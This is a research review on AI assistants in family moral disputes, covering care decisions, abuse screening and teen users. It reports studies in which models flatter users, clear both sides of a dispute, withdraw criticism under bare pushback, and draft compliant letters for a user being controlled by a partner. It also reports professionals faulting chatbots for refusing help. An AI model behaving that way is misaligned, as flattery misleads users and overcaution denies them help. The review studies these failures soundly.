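If people accept a recommendation without reasons as readily as one with reasons, they may also overlook the conditions attached to it. Absurd reasons did put people off, so Lena would probably notice a condition she knew to be false, such as an assumption that her mother lives alone. She is more likely to miss a condition she hasn't checked. When the verdict depends on whether the family can afford a night carer, the assistant could ask her to find out the price before giving its view.

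The assistant could also ask what she thinks before giving its own view. She could still be swayed, as Landes and colleagues' participants were even though they had already answered the dilemma once. But she could look back at her earlier answer, see whether she had changed her mind, and ask herself why.

Krügel and colleagues thought that chatbots should ideally decline to take a moral stance and set out the arguments on both sides, with a caveat. This avoids swaying users with a recommendation, but the choice of arguments can also sway them. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues asked 2,922 people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced view of the pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That was far more than the effect of the hidden arguments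 about basic income over eight weeks, probably because everyone in this experiment had been asked to discuss the topic. A lopsided list of considerations could have a similar effect on Lena.

The experiment doesn't show that the balanced version left people's views unchanged, because everyone in it discussed social media with one version or the other. Developers of a neutral assistant could test whether its list changes people's views by asking them about care homes before and after they read it, and comparing them with people who read nothing. If most readers' views shift in the same direction, the list favors one side.

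## Whether seeing the other side repairs relationships

If a one-sided list can change how Lena sees care homes, an account of Marco's reasons can presumably change how she sees him. Supporters of moral empathy want her to see him more accurately and want the two of them to get on better, but either could happen without the other. The best studies of these two outcomes don't involve AI.

### Stepping back from a quarrel

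*A Brief Intervention to Promote Conflict Reappraisal Preserves Marital Quality Over Time* (Finkel et al., 2013) followed 120 married couples from the Chicago area for two years. Every four months, both spouses rated their satisfaction, love, intimacy, trust, passion and commitment. From the second round on, they also described their most significant recent disagreement.

In the second year, a randomly chosen half of the couples did an extra seven-minute writing task three times. They wrote about how "a neutral third party who wants the best for all involved" might see the disagreement, what stopped them from taking that view during arguments, and how they might manage to take it over the next four months.

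Marital quality fell in both groups during the first year. In the second year, it levelled off among the couples who did the writing but kept falling among the others. The gap between the groups grew by about 0.05 every four months, reaching roughly 0.15 after a year, on a scale that averages six standardised measures. This effect is small, but the writing took only 21 minutes. The writers also became less distressed about their conflicts, which probably explains part of the benefit.

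The trial supports moral empathy only indirectly. The spouses imagined a kindly outsider, and a wife can do that without understanding why her husband minds so much. Both spouses did the writing, whereas Marco isn't in Lena's chat, and Finkel and colleagues leave open whether one spouse writing alone would be enough. The comparison couples had no extra writing task, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer thinking about the marriage. The marriages also only stopped getting worse, which might not help a couple already in trouble very much.

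An outsider's view may help because people think more sensibly about quarrels that aren't their own. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, asked 104 students to imagine that their partner, or their best friend's partner, had confessed to sleeping with a close friend. The students answered questions about how much more they needed to know, whether they would look for a compromise, how much they had considered other people's perspectives, and how many ways things might turn out. Those thinking about a friend's relationship scored much higher. Whether the relationship was their own or a friend's accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

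The researchers then asked some of another 120 students to think about their own situation using their own name and "he" or "she" instead of "I". These students scored about as well as students thinking about a friend. The technique also worked in a group of 469 adults who imagined a betrayal by a friend or relative, though the effect was smaller (it explained 1.5% of the variation, compared with 6% among the students). Adults over 60 were no wiser about their own problems than adults under 40.

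An assistant could easily borrow this by asking Lena, "If a friend told you this story about her brother, what would you want to know before you answered?" But the betrayals were imaginary, and the researchers didn't measure what happened to any relationship. A high score also may not always mean wisdom, since someone whose partner has slept with their close friend may have good reasons not to look for a compromise.

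### Imagining what someone thinks, and asking

Stepping back may calm Lena down, but it doesn't help her learn what Marco thinks. To do that, she could imagine his view (perspective-taking) or ask him about it (perspective-getting).

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments on whether taking another person's perspective helps people judge that person more accurately. About two-thirds of the 336 people who were given descriptions of such experiments expected it to help, but it brought no consistent gain on tasks ranging from reading emotions in faces to predicting which activities a partner enjoys. Across nine experiments on other people's preferences and opinions, it made guesses slightly worse on one measure of accuracy (d = 0.16) and made no reliable difference on two others.

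The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner about it. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements. One group of predictors used any method they liked. A second group first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner, and a third first spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

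| What the predictor did first | Average error, on a 7-point scale | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they had got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half of the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all of the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

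Asking about every statement greatly reduced the average error (d = 1.85), while imagining increased it (d = 0.68), although imagining didn't reliably reduce the number of exactly correct guesses. People who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. The statements were deliberately unrelated, so in a real family one answer might reveal more about the others. Still, Lena shouldn't assume that asking Marco about the promise tells her what he thinks about the cost of a night carer.

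The last column is the most worrying because it shows that people thought, on average, they had got more than twice as many answers right as they had. Those who had imagined the other person's view were also about as confident as those who had asked about it. According to *Through a looking glass darkly*, people seem largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works, so Lena can't rely on her feeling that she has understood Marco.

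Admittedly, the people who asked had practically been given the answers, and Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that the advice looks obvious. Their couples also weren't quarrelling. Marco might answer "because we promised" and leave out that he can't bear the thought of visiting their mother in an institution. Eyal and colleagues accept that what people say about themselves is less reliable when the topic pressures them to give a particular answer.

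A stronger argument for imagining the other side's view is that it might work better in a quarrel than it did in these tests. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and perspective-taking sometimes weakens that assumption. When two people are known to disagree, weakening it will bring their guesses about each other closer to the truth. But Lena already knows that Marco disagrees with her. She needs to know why, and a reminder that he isn't like her won't tell her that. Epley argues in *Be Mindwise* that imagining an opponent's view can even push the two sides further apart.

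### Helping Lena to ask

When an assistant explains Marco to Lena, she is in much the same position as the people who wrote about their partner's day, except that her explanation comes from an assistant that has never met him. Suppose it tells her that Marco probably feels guilty for doing less of the caring. This guess fits everything she has typed, because she chose what to type. She opens her next conversation with Marco by saying "I know you feel guilty". He has actually been thinking about how their aunt died in a bad care home, and he concludes that his sister isn't listening.

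It is therefore safest to turn the guesses from the step-by-step method for moral empathy into questions. If the assistant suggests three possible reasons, Lena is less likely to ask only about the one she already suspects. An open question such as "What did you think we were promising Mum?" lets Marco say something she hasn't thought of, while "Do you feel guilty?" only lets him confirm or deny her theory. She could then restate his answer in her own words and let him correct it. If she returns to the chat, the assistant should ask what he said and drop any guess that doesn't fit his answer.

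If she can't ask him, perhaps because they aren't speaking, the assistant does better to admit that the reason is unknown: "I don't know why this matters so much to him, and from what you've told me, you don't know yet either." That is less satisfying than an explanation, but it keeps her from acting on a wrong one.

### Arguing from the other person's values

Once Lena knows that Marco cares most about keeping his word, she could appeal to that. Saying "We promised she'd be safe, and I don't think we can keep that promise at home" might persuade him when "I'm exhausted" hasn't.

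Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2015) tested this kind of moral reframing on political issues in *From Gulf to Bridge*. When they asked liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, only 9% appealed to values more typical of conservatives, such as loyalty, while 69% appealed to liberal ones, such as fairness. Similarly, only 8% of conservatives appealed to liberal values when asked to persuade liberals to make English the official language. In further experiments, people were generally more open to a position they opposed when the argument for it drew on their own values. Conservatives, for example, responded better to a message that described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans. Jan Voelkel and Feinberg (2018) later found a similar effect on support for presidential candidates.

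Most people don't reframe their arguments unprompted, and an assistant could help them do it. But these experiments measured whether strangers' messages changed political opinions, not whether two relatives got on better. Marco has also known Lena all her life. If she has never shown much interest in promises, he will notice that she is bringing one up now because it helps her case.

### AI help for one person

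The first large trial of AI in live disagreements was also about politics. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, paired Americans who disagreed about gun control and had them chat online. In some pairs, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, offered one person ways to reword a message before sending it. The rewordings restated the partner's point, validated it or were more polite, and people accepted one about two-thirds of the time. Their partners then rated the conversation more highly, while opinions on gun control barely moved. So a disagreement can become more pleasant without either person giving way, at least between strangers who have no relationship to maintain afterward.

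*The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial much closer to Lena's situation, because one person talked to an AI about a real problem in a relationship that continued afterwards. The trial recruited 258 people, mostly in the UK, and excluded anyone who reported domestic violence. About half talked to Amanda, a chatbot instructed to act as a relationship therapist and withhold advice for at least ten exchanges. The others did a version of Finkel's writing task.

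Both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures over the following two weeks. People's ratings of how well they communicated about the problem (d = 0.55) and how distressed they felt about it (d = 0.43) improved moderately, but their overall satisfaction with the relationship improved slightly (d = 0.17). The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would do better than the writing, but the two did almost equally well.

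The study had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of this improvement either method caused. People often volunteer for such a study when a problem is at its worst, and it might have eased anyway. All the ratings also came from one partner, and the other might have described the fortnight differently. But if the result holds, it counts against the view that an assistant must explain the absent party to be useful, because writing answers to three good questions did about as well as a sympathetic conversation. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Amanda*, a test of a voice version with 54 people, also reports improvements, but before-and-after ratings can't show what caused them.

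Preparation with an AI can also make a person less ready to listen. One participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* asked for evidence that her feelings were legitimate so that she could explain them to her family, which may have helped her speak up. Another found that the AI's agreement sometimes strengthened his conviction, which makes it harder to ask someone an open question. Flattering advice also made people less willing to make amends in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

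### AI that both people can see

Some newer tools mediate the conversation between the two people, which largely solves the problem of one-sided accounts. In *SpeakSoftly*, Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026) built a chat app for couples that holds back an aggressive message and suggests another wording. On request, it also helps users work out what they and their partner feel and need. The researchers compared no help with a bare warning, brief neutral help, and longer, warmer help.

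In the main phase, 31 people discussed real disagreements of moderate intensity with their partners for up to 16 minutes at a time. With the warmer version, their median rating for self-reflection and for understanding their partner was 6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.17 without help. The brief version improved people's ratings of their own behaviour but did not reliably improve their ratings of how well they understood each other. The couples then had four weeks to use the app in their own arguments. Only 14 people completed this phase, too few for statistical tests, and some said they had no patience for long texts during a real argument. If Tom is typing while angry, one question will probably help him more than a careful essay.

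Many participants credited the pause itself, because the pop-up stopped them from sending the first thing they typed. A timer might therefore have had some of the same effect.

In *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied closeness rather than conflict. Their chatbot took 36 couples through a series of personal questions. People opened up more when the chatbot was supportive towards each of them, but they felt reliably closer only when it also prompted them to support each other. An assistant may therefore help Lena and Marco more by getting one of them to say something kind to the other than by being kind to each of them in separate chats.

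An AI can also mediate a dispute directly. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, gave people in a dispute an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs. It may also have been better at helping people reach deals that benefited both sides, but the evidence for this was only borderline.

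Trade-offs suit some parts of a family quarrel. Marco could take two nights a week in exchange for a trial month at home. But there is no partial version of baptising Daniel's son, and Daniel's parents might be offended if a mediator suggested they give up the baptism in exchange for more weekends with the baby. Chan and colleagues also cite a worry that couples who see a chatbot as a referee will start competing over who is right, a particular danger in a moral dispute.

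*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an AI that prepares someone for a mediation and writes a summary for the mediator. Its two studies, with 38 and 22 people, used a scenario about roommates and asked about attitudes immediately after the preparation. The researchers didn't test the mediation itself. They plan to prepare all parties to a dispute at once and to extend the system to family disputes.

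The most useful conversation for Lena's family might have been one with her mother, several years ago, about what care she would want. Deciding this ahead of time is called *advance care planning*. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), people who tried an AI agent for this planning thought the agent could also help with difficult family conversations, but the study didn't test it on a family in dispute. It is probably too late for Lena's mother, but Lena and Marco could still have that conversation about their own care.

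### Rehearsing the conversation

Lena could also practise on a simulated Marco. *ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025) describes a tool that lets people upload a real quarrel with a partner, mark their own unhelpful behaviour and try out different responses in a simulated conversation. Three experts thought it realistic and useful, but the researchers hadn't yet tested whether it helped couples.

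*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) is the largest experiment on practice, with 968 people having 2,904 conversations with language models. It tested whether personal feedback from an AI coach made people better at expressing empathy, and found that practice with the models helped. But expressing empathy better to a model doesn't show that someone's relationship with, say, a brother will improve.

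Participants in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) doubted that last step. One said no AI can predict what happens "if you go into a fight or flight mode" during the real conversation. Some wanted the AI to frustrate them, as a real opponent would.

Rehearsal has the same weakness as imagining. The simulated Marco is based only on what Lena has said about her brother, so she could practise against a caricature and come away feeling well prepared. It would be safer to practise her own part, such as asking the question without accusing him and staying calm if he gets angry. The assistant could also play several versions of Marco, including one who agrees at once and one who brings up something she had forgotten. That would at least make it hard for her to believe she knows what he will say.

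### What the trials measured

Nearly all the results are people's own ratings, and few researchers went back to people later.

| What people did | What the researchers measured | When |
|---|---|---|
| Both spouses wrote about their conflicts, without AI | Both spouses' ratings of the marriage | Over the following year |
| One partner used the Amanda chatbot or did the writing task | That partner's ratings of the relationship and the problem | Straight afterwards and two weeks later |
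| Couples argued by text with prompts from an AI | Their ratings of the conversation, themselves and the relationship | The same day |
| Two people had an AI mediator in a dispute | Negative emotion and joint gains | During the dispute |
| One person prepared for mediation with an AI | That person's attitudes | Straight afterwards |
| People practised empathy on a language model | How well they expressed it | During the practice |

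Of the trials here, only the writing trial and the Amanda trial provide much evidence about how a relationship went after the exercise. Both relied on what people reported, and neither counted apologies, visits or agreements kept.

The evidence is thinnest for families like Tom's and Daniel's. Most of the relationship trials recruited couples, and none was designed to study disputes about religion or diet. *Love Together, Parent Together (L2P2)* is a plan to try Finkel's writing task with parents of young children, but it concerns the parents' relationship with each other, not with the grandparents.

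UC Irvine has registered a trial with parents and their children, including children aged 12 to 17. For four weeks, one group will use a chatbot during arguments or serious discussions, and the other will try to take a break before having them. The researchers expect 120 participants, but the trial is listed as not yet recruiting. The comparison is useful because it could show whether a chatbot helps more than a break does. But if most of the arguments are about everyday matters such as homework, the results may not apply well to moral disagreements, such as those over baptism.

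Results from couples may not carry over to a religious dispute, because understanding the other side could make the dispute more painful. Suppose Daniel asks his mother what the baptism means to her, and she tells him she lies awake afraid for the baby's soul. He had assumed she was worried about what the neighbours would think. He now understands her much better, but he still can't make the vows and feels worse about refusing. She may have taken his question as a sign he was coming round. In a year, they might be closer because of that conversation, or they might be avoiding each other, and these trials don't show which is more likely.

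## Disputes that involve coercion, abuse or neglect

The Amanda trial was right to exclude people who reported domestic violence. A violent partner may hit a woman for asking why something matters so much to him, whereas Daniel and his mother may avoid each other for months if his question goes badly.

### Signs that end neutrality

*Perspectives and preferences of domestic violence survivors regarding digital platform* defines domestic violence as a pattern of abusive behaviour that one member of a household uses to gain or keep power over another. The definition covers partners, children and elderly relatives, and includes economic and psychological harm. A family can have both such a pattern and a sincere moral disagreement, so the assistant has to separate the disputed question from how people are behaving in the dispute.

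| | Still a contested moral question | No longer one |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Marco says he'd find it hard to forgive Lena | Marco says she'll be sorry if she signs |
| Money | Daniel's parents wonder why they pay his rent | A relative keeps someone's wages or pension from them |
| Movement | A couple disagree about sharing their locations | One of them demands it and punishes a refusal |
| Religion | Daniel's parents keep asking about the baptism | They threaten him, or have the baby baptised in secret |
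| A dependent adult | Lena and Marco disagree about the care home | Nobody makes sure their mother is fed, clean and safe |
| A child | Tom's parents serve his daughter sausages | They hit her when she won't eat them |

For adults, much depends on whether they can safely refuse. Daniel's parents can ask repeatedly, and even sulk, as long as he can say no without risking his safety, his own money or his child. If they stop paying half his rent, they are putting heavy pressure on him, but they are withdrawing a gift rather than taking money that belongs to him. Tom's daughter and Lena's mother can't protect themselves by refusing, so the assistant should ask whether somebody is keeping them safe.

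Whether to baptise babies remains a contested question even when someone makes threats about it. The assistant can stay neutral on that question and still tell Daniel that his parents are wrong to threaten him, whether or not OpenAI's exception for violations of fundamental rights covers their threats.

### How each view can fail

A woman might tell an assistant that her boyfriend wants to track her phone and says that if she loved him she'd have nothing to hide. A neutral reply that some couples share their locations and others value privacy would be true, but it would treat his pressure on her as just another opinion about privacy.

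When a woman is about to give in to her boyfriend's demands, an assistant that encourages moral empathy might suggest that he is anxious because his last girlfriend cheated on him. He has probably told her that himself, and it may be why she is about to give in. In *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse* (Lombard, Butterby and colleagues, 2026), a survivor in Finland told interviewers that family counsellors and church workers respond with "Nonsense, try to get along". She thought a chatbot never would. That was probably too hopeful, since researchers have found models recommending "communication" in cases where Reddit users advised leaving.

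An assistant can also do harm by confidently calling something abuse when it isn't. If Lena writes that her brother Marco keeps their mother's bank card and won't show her the statements, an assistant might call this financial abuse. But Marco may have legal authority over the account, pay all their mother's bills from it, and be refusing only because he and Lena are barely speaking. One-sided accounts are weak evidence, and the assistant's accusation could lead Lena to report an innocent brother.

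### How mediators screen for abuse

Family mediators face the same uncertainty, and they usually deal with it before the first joint session. They talk to each person alone, because people are unlikely to admit they are frightened in front of the person they fear. They ask whether either person has hit, threatened, followed or monitored the other, and whether there are weapons or court orders. They also ask what happens when the two disagree, and whether each could turn down a proposal during mediation and go home safely. Good mediators keep checking throughout the sessions.

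If the answers are worrying, the mediator may put the two people in separate rooms and carry proposals between them, let a supporter or lawyer attend, or refuse to mediate at all. Mediation depends on both people being able to bargain. A woman who expects a beating for saying no will agree to almost anything, and the session may also reveal to her abuser that she plans to leave. The Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women, requires member countries to ban compulsory mediation in such cases.

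An assistant can borrow the questions. It can ask "What would happen if you said no?" to learn whether the user is free to refuse, and "What happened the last time you disagreed?" to learn about past consequences. It can also ask, "Is there anything you don't say because you're afraid of how he'd react?" The assistant can ask all of these without accusing anyone. If the answer is "he'd grumble and then forget about it", the assistant can go back to the original disagreement.

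An AI assistant doesn't hear from the other person, can't see that a user has gone pale, and usually can't check on her the next week. It also can't be sure that the user is the one in danger. Someone who controls a partner may describe himself as the victim, or ask for help justifying what he does. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), an audit of six AI systems, found that the two that usually refused to justify abuse refused less reliably when the target was a partner instead of a stranger. The assistant should therefore also ask, "What happens when she says no to you?"

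### Missed signs

The woman whose boyfriend wants to track her comes from a test by the same three researchers, *Same violence, different answer* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026). She asks for help with a letter that apologises for refusing, takes all the blame and promises to comply. The researchers sent versions of her message to seven models in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies. They recorded whether the model wrote the letter and, separately, whether it called the boyfriend's conduct control, told her she wasn't at fault, and treated the decision as hers. The last three are much the same as what the World Health Organization expects of health workers who see victims of partner violence.

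GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five models wrote some version of it in 30% of their English replies and 80% of their Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash did not write it in 84% of its English replies, but only 2% of its Chinese ones.

Models often wrote a letter even when they had recognised the control. Of the letters those five models wrote, 67% came in replies that had identified it. In one reply, Gemini 3.5 Flash told the woman that her boyfriend's argument was a form of manipulation. He would read only the letter it then drafted, in which she agreed to turn on location sharing.

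The boyfriend's excuse also affected how often the five models withheld the letter. They withheld it 45% of the time when he claimed only to love her or said that an ex had cheated on him, and 67% of the time when he said he wanted to keep her safe. The result for the cheating excuse matters to anyone training an assistant in moral empathy, because such an assistant looks for sincere reasons like an old hurt, and that hurt may be real without entitling him to track her.

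The study used one scripted situation and looked only at first replies, so it can't show whether a model would have recovered later.

Practical advice can also overlook the danger a user is in. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for victims of partner violence. The questions came from online forums and earlier research, and concerned abuse through technology, such as spyware and hijacked accounts. Experts judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and 60% lacked critical safety warnings. Some survivors who read the answers worried that the advice ignored the risk of escalation. A woman who suddenly changes all her passwords, for example, may alert her partner that she is preparing to leave.

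Models are better at detecting danger when they are told to look for it. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were highly accurate at identifying the type of risk in case descriptions based on people's own accounts of partner violence, suicidality or substance misuse. But in earlier research that the paper cites, the relationship chatbot Amanda picked up only a minority of the risks that a human coder noticed in its conversations. Lena's case is closer to those conversations, because she is more likely to mention her fear in passing than to ask an assistant to assess it.

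### False alarms

Every case description in that study came from someone who had lived through the problem, so the study couldn't show how often a model mistakes an ordinary quarrel for abuse. Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*. They gave four models 475 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice and asked whether each described partner violence, which they defined broadly. The GPT model and Grok 3 classified roughly 12 to 20% of the posts as partner violence, while Gemini 3 and Llama 4 classified 30 to 40% that way. No expert had labelled the posts, so we can't tell whether the first two models missed a lot of abuse or the other two overreported it.

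The researchers also swapped the genders while keeping the stories the same. When the writer was a man, all four models flagged violence less often if his partner was a woman than if his partner was a man. When the writer was a woman, Gemini 3 and Llama 4 flagged it more often if her partner was a woman than if her partner was a man. The GPT model flagged it in 16% of the posts when a woman wrote about a man, and in 12% when a man wrote about a woman.

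Even an accurate assistant would raise many false alarms if abuse were uncommon among the quarrels it hears about. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of these quarrels involve coercion, and that the assistant suspects it in 90% of those and in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 quarrels, it would rightly suspect 45 and wrongly suspect 95, so about two-thirds of its suspicions would be mistaken. A suspicion that is wrong this often doesn't justify calling someone an abuser, but it does justify asking whether anyone is afraid, which would do an innocent family little harm.

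### Users under 18

In one hypothetical case, Daniel is fifteen and no longer believes, but his parents still take him to church every Sunday. In another, Tom is fourteen and has given up meat, but his mother still cooks what she always has.

Their parents have some authority. They can generally decide how the family spends Sunday morning, and they don't have to cook two dinners. But the boys' consciences count too. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child protects a child's freedom of thought, conscience and religion, along with the parents' right to guide the child in a way that suits his growing maturity. So Daniel has a stronger claim to stay at home at fifteen than he had at six, though the convention doesn't set an age for this. Safety comes before both the parents' authority and the boys' consciences. If Daniel's father hits him for refusing, or Tom's mother locks away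 all other food until he eats the meat, the assistant shouldn't treat this as a difference of values.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments for users aged 13 to 17: to put their safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage support from people offline, to treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and to be clear about what they can expect. OpenAI also says that when there is a credible risk, the assistant should encourage teenagers to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults, and should refuse to help conceal harm.

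These principles suggest some answers for both boys, though they don't settle either dispute. If Daniel asks how to avoid telling his parents that he has stopped believing, the assistant should first ask what would happen at home if they found out. It can then help him decide whether and when to tell them, because he isn't concealing harm. It should check that Tom is eating enough, since a moral reason for avoiding food can sometimes hide an eating disorder. Then it should help him talk to his mother or plan a meal he can cook himself.

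OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that parents with linked accounts receive safety notifications in limited high-risk situations, and that the company is adding notifications about eating disorders. If the system mistook Tom's vegetarianism for an eating disorder, his mother might get an alert that seemed to prove her right.

A notification is more dangerous if the parent is the one doing the harm. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, checked 17 published sets of safety categories and found no category for a child who reveals that someone is hurting them. They also wrote five messages like those abused children send and tried each on six chat products. All six recognised the abuse when the child said it was happening to a friend. But none of the 30 replies asked an open follow-up question, which specialists in interviewing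 children recommend when a child has hinted at something.

Professionals make similar complaints. For *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) showed chatbot replies to 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people. These professionals criticised replies that refused to help, gave advice before asking any questions, or assumed that a parent was safe to talk to. One warned that telling children that school staff must report abuse, though accurate, may scare them out of seeking help. But hiding this from them would be unfair. The assistant could suggest that Daniel ask a teacher what she would have to report before he tells her everything.

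### Three changes to Lena's story

The reply to Lena's question about the care home should change if she adds any of three details.

Suppose she mentions that on Marco's nights he goes home once their mother is asleep. The promise can now wait.

> Who will be with your mother tonight? If she wanders, she shouldn't be alone in the house. Can you, Marco or someone else stay with her until you've found a longer-term arrangement?

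The assistant can be firm about this even if Marco honestly believes that their mother never wakes, because the advice doesn't depend on his motives. It would be the same if Lena were the one who went out. *Behind Closed Doors* lists cognitive impairment, dependence and isolation among the factors most consistently linked to the abuse of older people, so it is also worth asking how their mother is at other times. If nobody will stay with her, Lena should call social services, or the emergency services if her mother is missing or hurt. Her mother may not have to move, since a night carer might also keep her safe.

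Now suppose Marco controls their mother's money and says there isn't enough for a night carer. The assistant's earlier verdict relied on the family being unable to afford one, but Lena has only Marco's word for this.

> Have you seen the figures yourself? And does Marco have legal authority over your mother's money? I can't tell whether he's doing anything wrong, but you need to know what she can afford before you decide.

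The assistant should also ask whether their mother has signed anything recently. *The association between older adult abuse and emergency department attendance* lists pressing an older person to sign documents or change a will as a form of financial abuse, and cites an estimate that 10% of people over 65 experience some kind of abuse. If Marco shows Lena the accounts and they are in order, the two can go back to discussing the promise. If he refuses, she can take her concerns to the bank or a lawyer without accusing him of theft.

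Finally, suppose Lena says she is afraid of Marco. Much of the advice that suited the original case would now be risky, such as showing him the chat or asking him what he thought they were promising.

> You said you're afraid of him. What has happened before when you've disagreed? Could he read these messages? You don't have to talk to him about the care home to get help with your mother.

If Lena answers that Marco once shouted at her at a funeral and she hates rows, a conversation with a cousin present may be enough. If he pushed her against a wall last month, the assistant should tell her that this was wrong and not her fault. It shouldn't draft an apology or suggest that she meet him alone. It can help her contact a domestic abuse service and ask a social worker to deal with Marco about the care, but it should leave the decisions to her unless someone is in immediate danger. Because Marco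 is sometimes alone with Lena's mother at night, the assistant should also ask whether her mother is afraid of him.

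## How to test an assistant on these conversations

A developer has to test its assistant on sample disputes before Lena uses it, because the developer doesn't know who Marco is and can't ask him whether the assistant treated him fairly. The assistant can fail in at least five ways, and fixing one failure can cause another. For instance, a model trained to stop siding with users may start scolding users who did nothing wrong.

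| Failure | What it might look like | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Siding with the user | Daniel hears that his father was unreasonable, and his father hears the same about Daniel | Tell the dispute from each side and compare the answers |
| Needless criticism | The assistant calls Lena selfish for wanting one full night's sleep a week | Include users who did nothing wrong |
| Empty balance | "There are good points on both sides. Only you can decide." | Check whether the reply gives either side's reasons |
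| Caricature of the absent party | "Your mother cares more about appearances than about you." | Ask people who share the mother's view whether it describes them |
| Collapse under pushback | Daniel says "That's a bit harsh", and the assistant takes back its criticism | Object without a new reason, then object with one |

The pushback test needs both kinds of objection, because an assistant that never changed its mind would pass the first.

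The test also needs long conversations. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people talk to a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. OpenAI's test of how well models follow its Model Spec uses short exchanges, so it would miss this effect. Anthropic's stress test comes closer to measuring it because it makes a model continue a conversation that has already gone wrong.

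### What ELEPHANT measures

Much of the recent research uses a test from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The test is based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. An assistant can protect a user's face by affirming them or by not challenging them, and ELEPHANT measures four ways of doing this too much.

| Measure | What counts as sycophantic | Models | People |
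|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Telling users that their feelings or perspective are right | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting the user's assumptions without question | 88% | 60% |
| Moral | Telling both parties to a conflict that they aren't at fault | 48% | Not measured |

The first three rows use the same 3,027 requests for advice as the research on flattery. GPT-4o reads each reply and answers yes or no for each measure. A model's score is its own rate minus the human rate, so zero means it affirms users as often as people do. On the 2,000 forum posts where the community had blamed the writer, the models' rate averaged 46 points above the human rate. The researchers also collected 3,777 statements that contain a shaky assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Models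 left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time.

The fourth measure is a paired-perspective test, which presents the same dispute from each side and compares the model's answers. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as the other party might tell it. They then asked each model whether the writer of each version was at fault. A model shouldn't side with both parties, whichever one the forum favored, so this comparison largely removes the worry that a model may simply disagree with the forum.

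The 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, varied widely. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each cleared both tellers in 15% of the pairs, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40%, and the small Llama 3 8B in 68%.

Some of the measures fit certain views of the assistant's job better than others. A neutral reply to Daniel, however fair, would probably count as indirect. An assistant that practised moral empathy would score badly on validation, because it would tell Daniel that it hurts to have his father hang up on him, and tell his father that it hurts to hear his faith called a fairy tale. Models validated both tellers in 60% of the pairs, but an assistant can sympathise with two people who are both upset without being inconsistent.

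The rewritten posts are also unreliable. Wang (2026) checked them in a five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, and found that 52% had lost important details. When only the faithful pairs were counted, the measured rate of moral sycophancy was 13 percentage points lower, though still substantial. If a rewrite leaves out what the other party did wrong, a model that finds neither narrator at fault may have judged two different stories correctly.

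### Newer models, and the apps people use

Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, which software developers use to send text to a model. Daniel uses a chat app, where the company may add its own instructions and settings. In a study from November 2026, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters gave four models 1,000 of the ELEPHANT pairs through both a programming interface and a chat app. The table shows how often each model cleared both tellers.

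| Model | Programming interface | Chat app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

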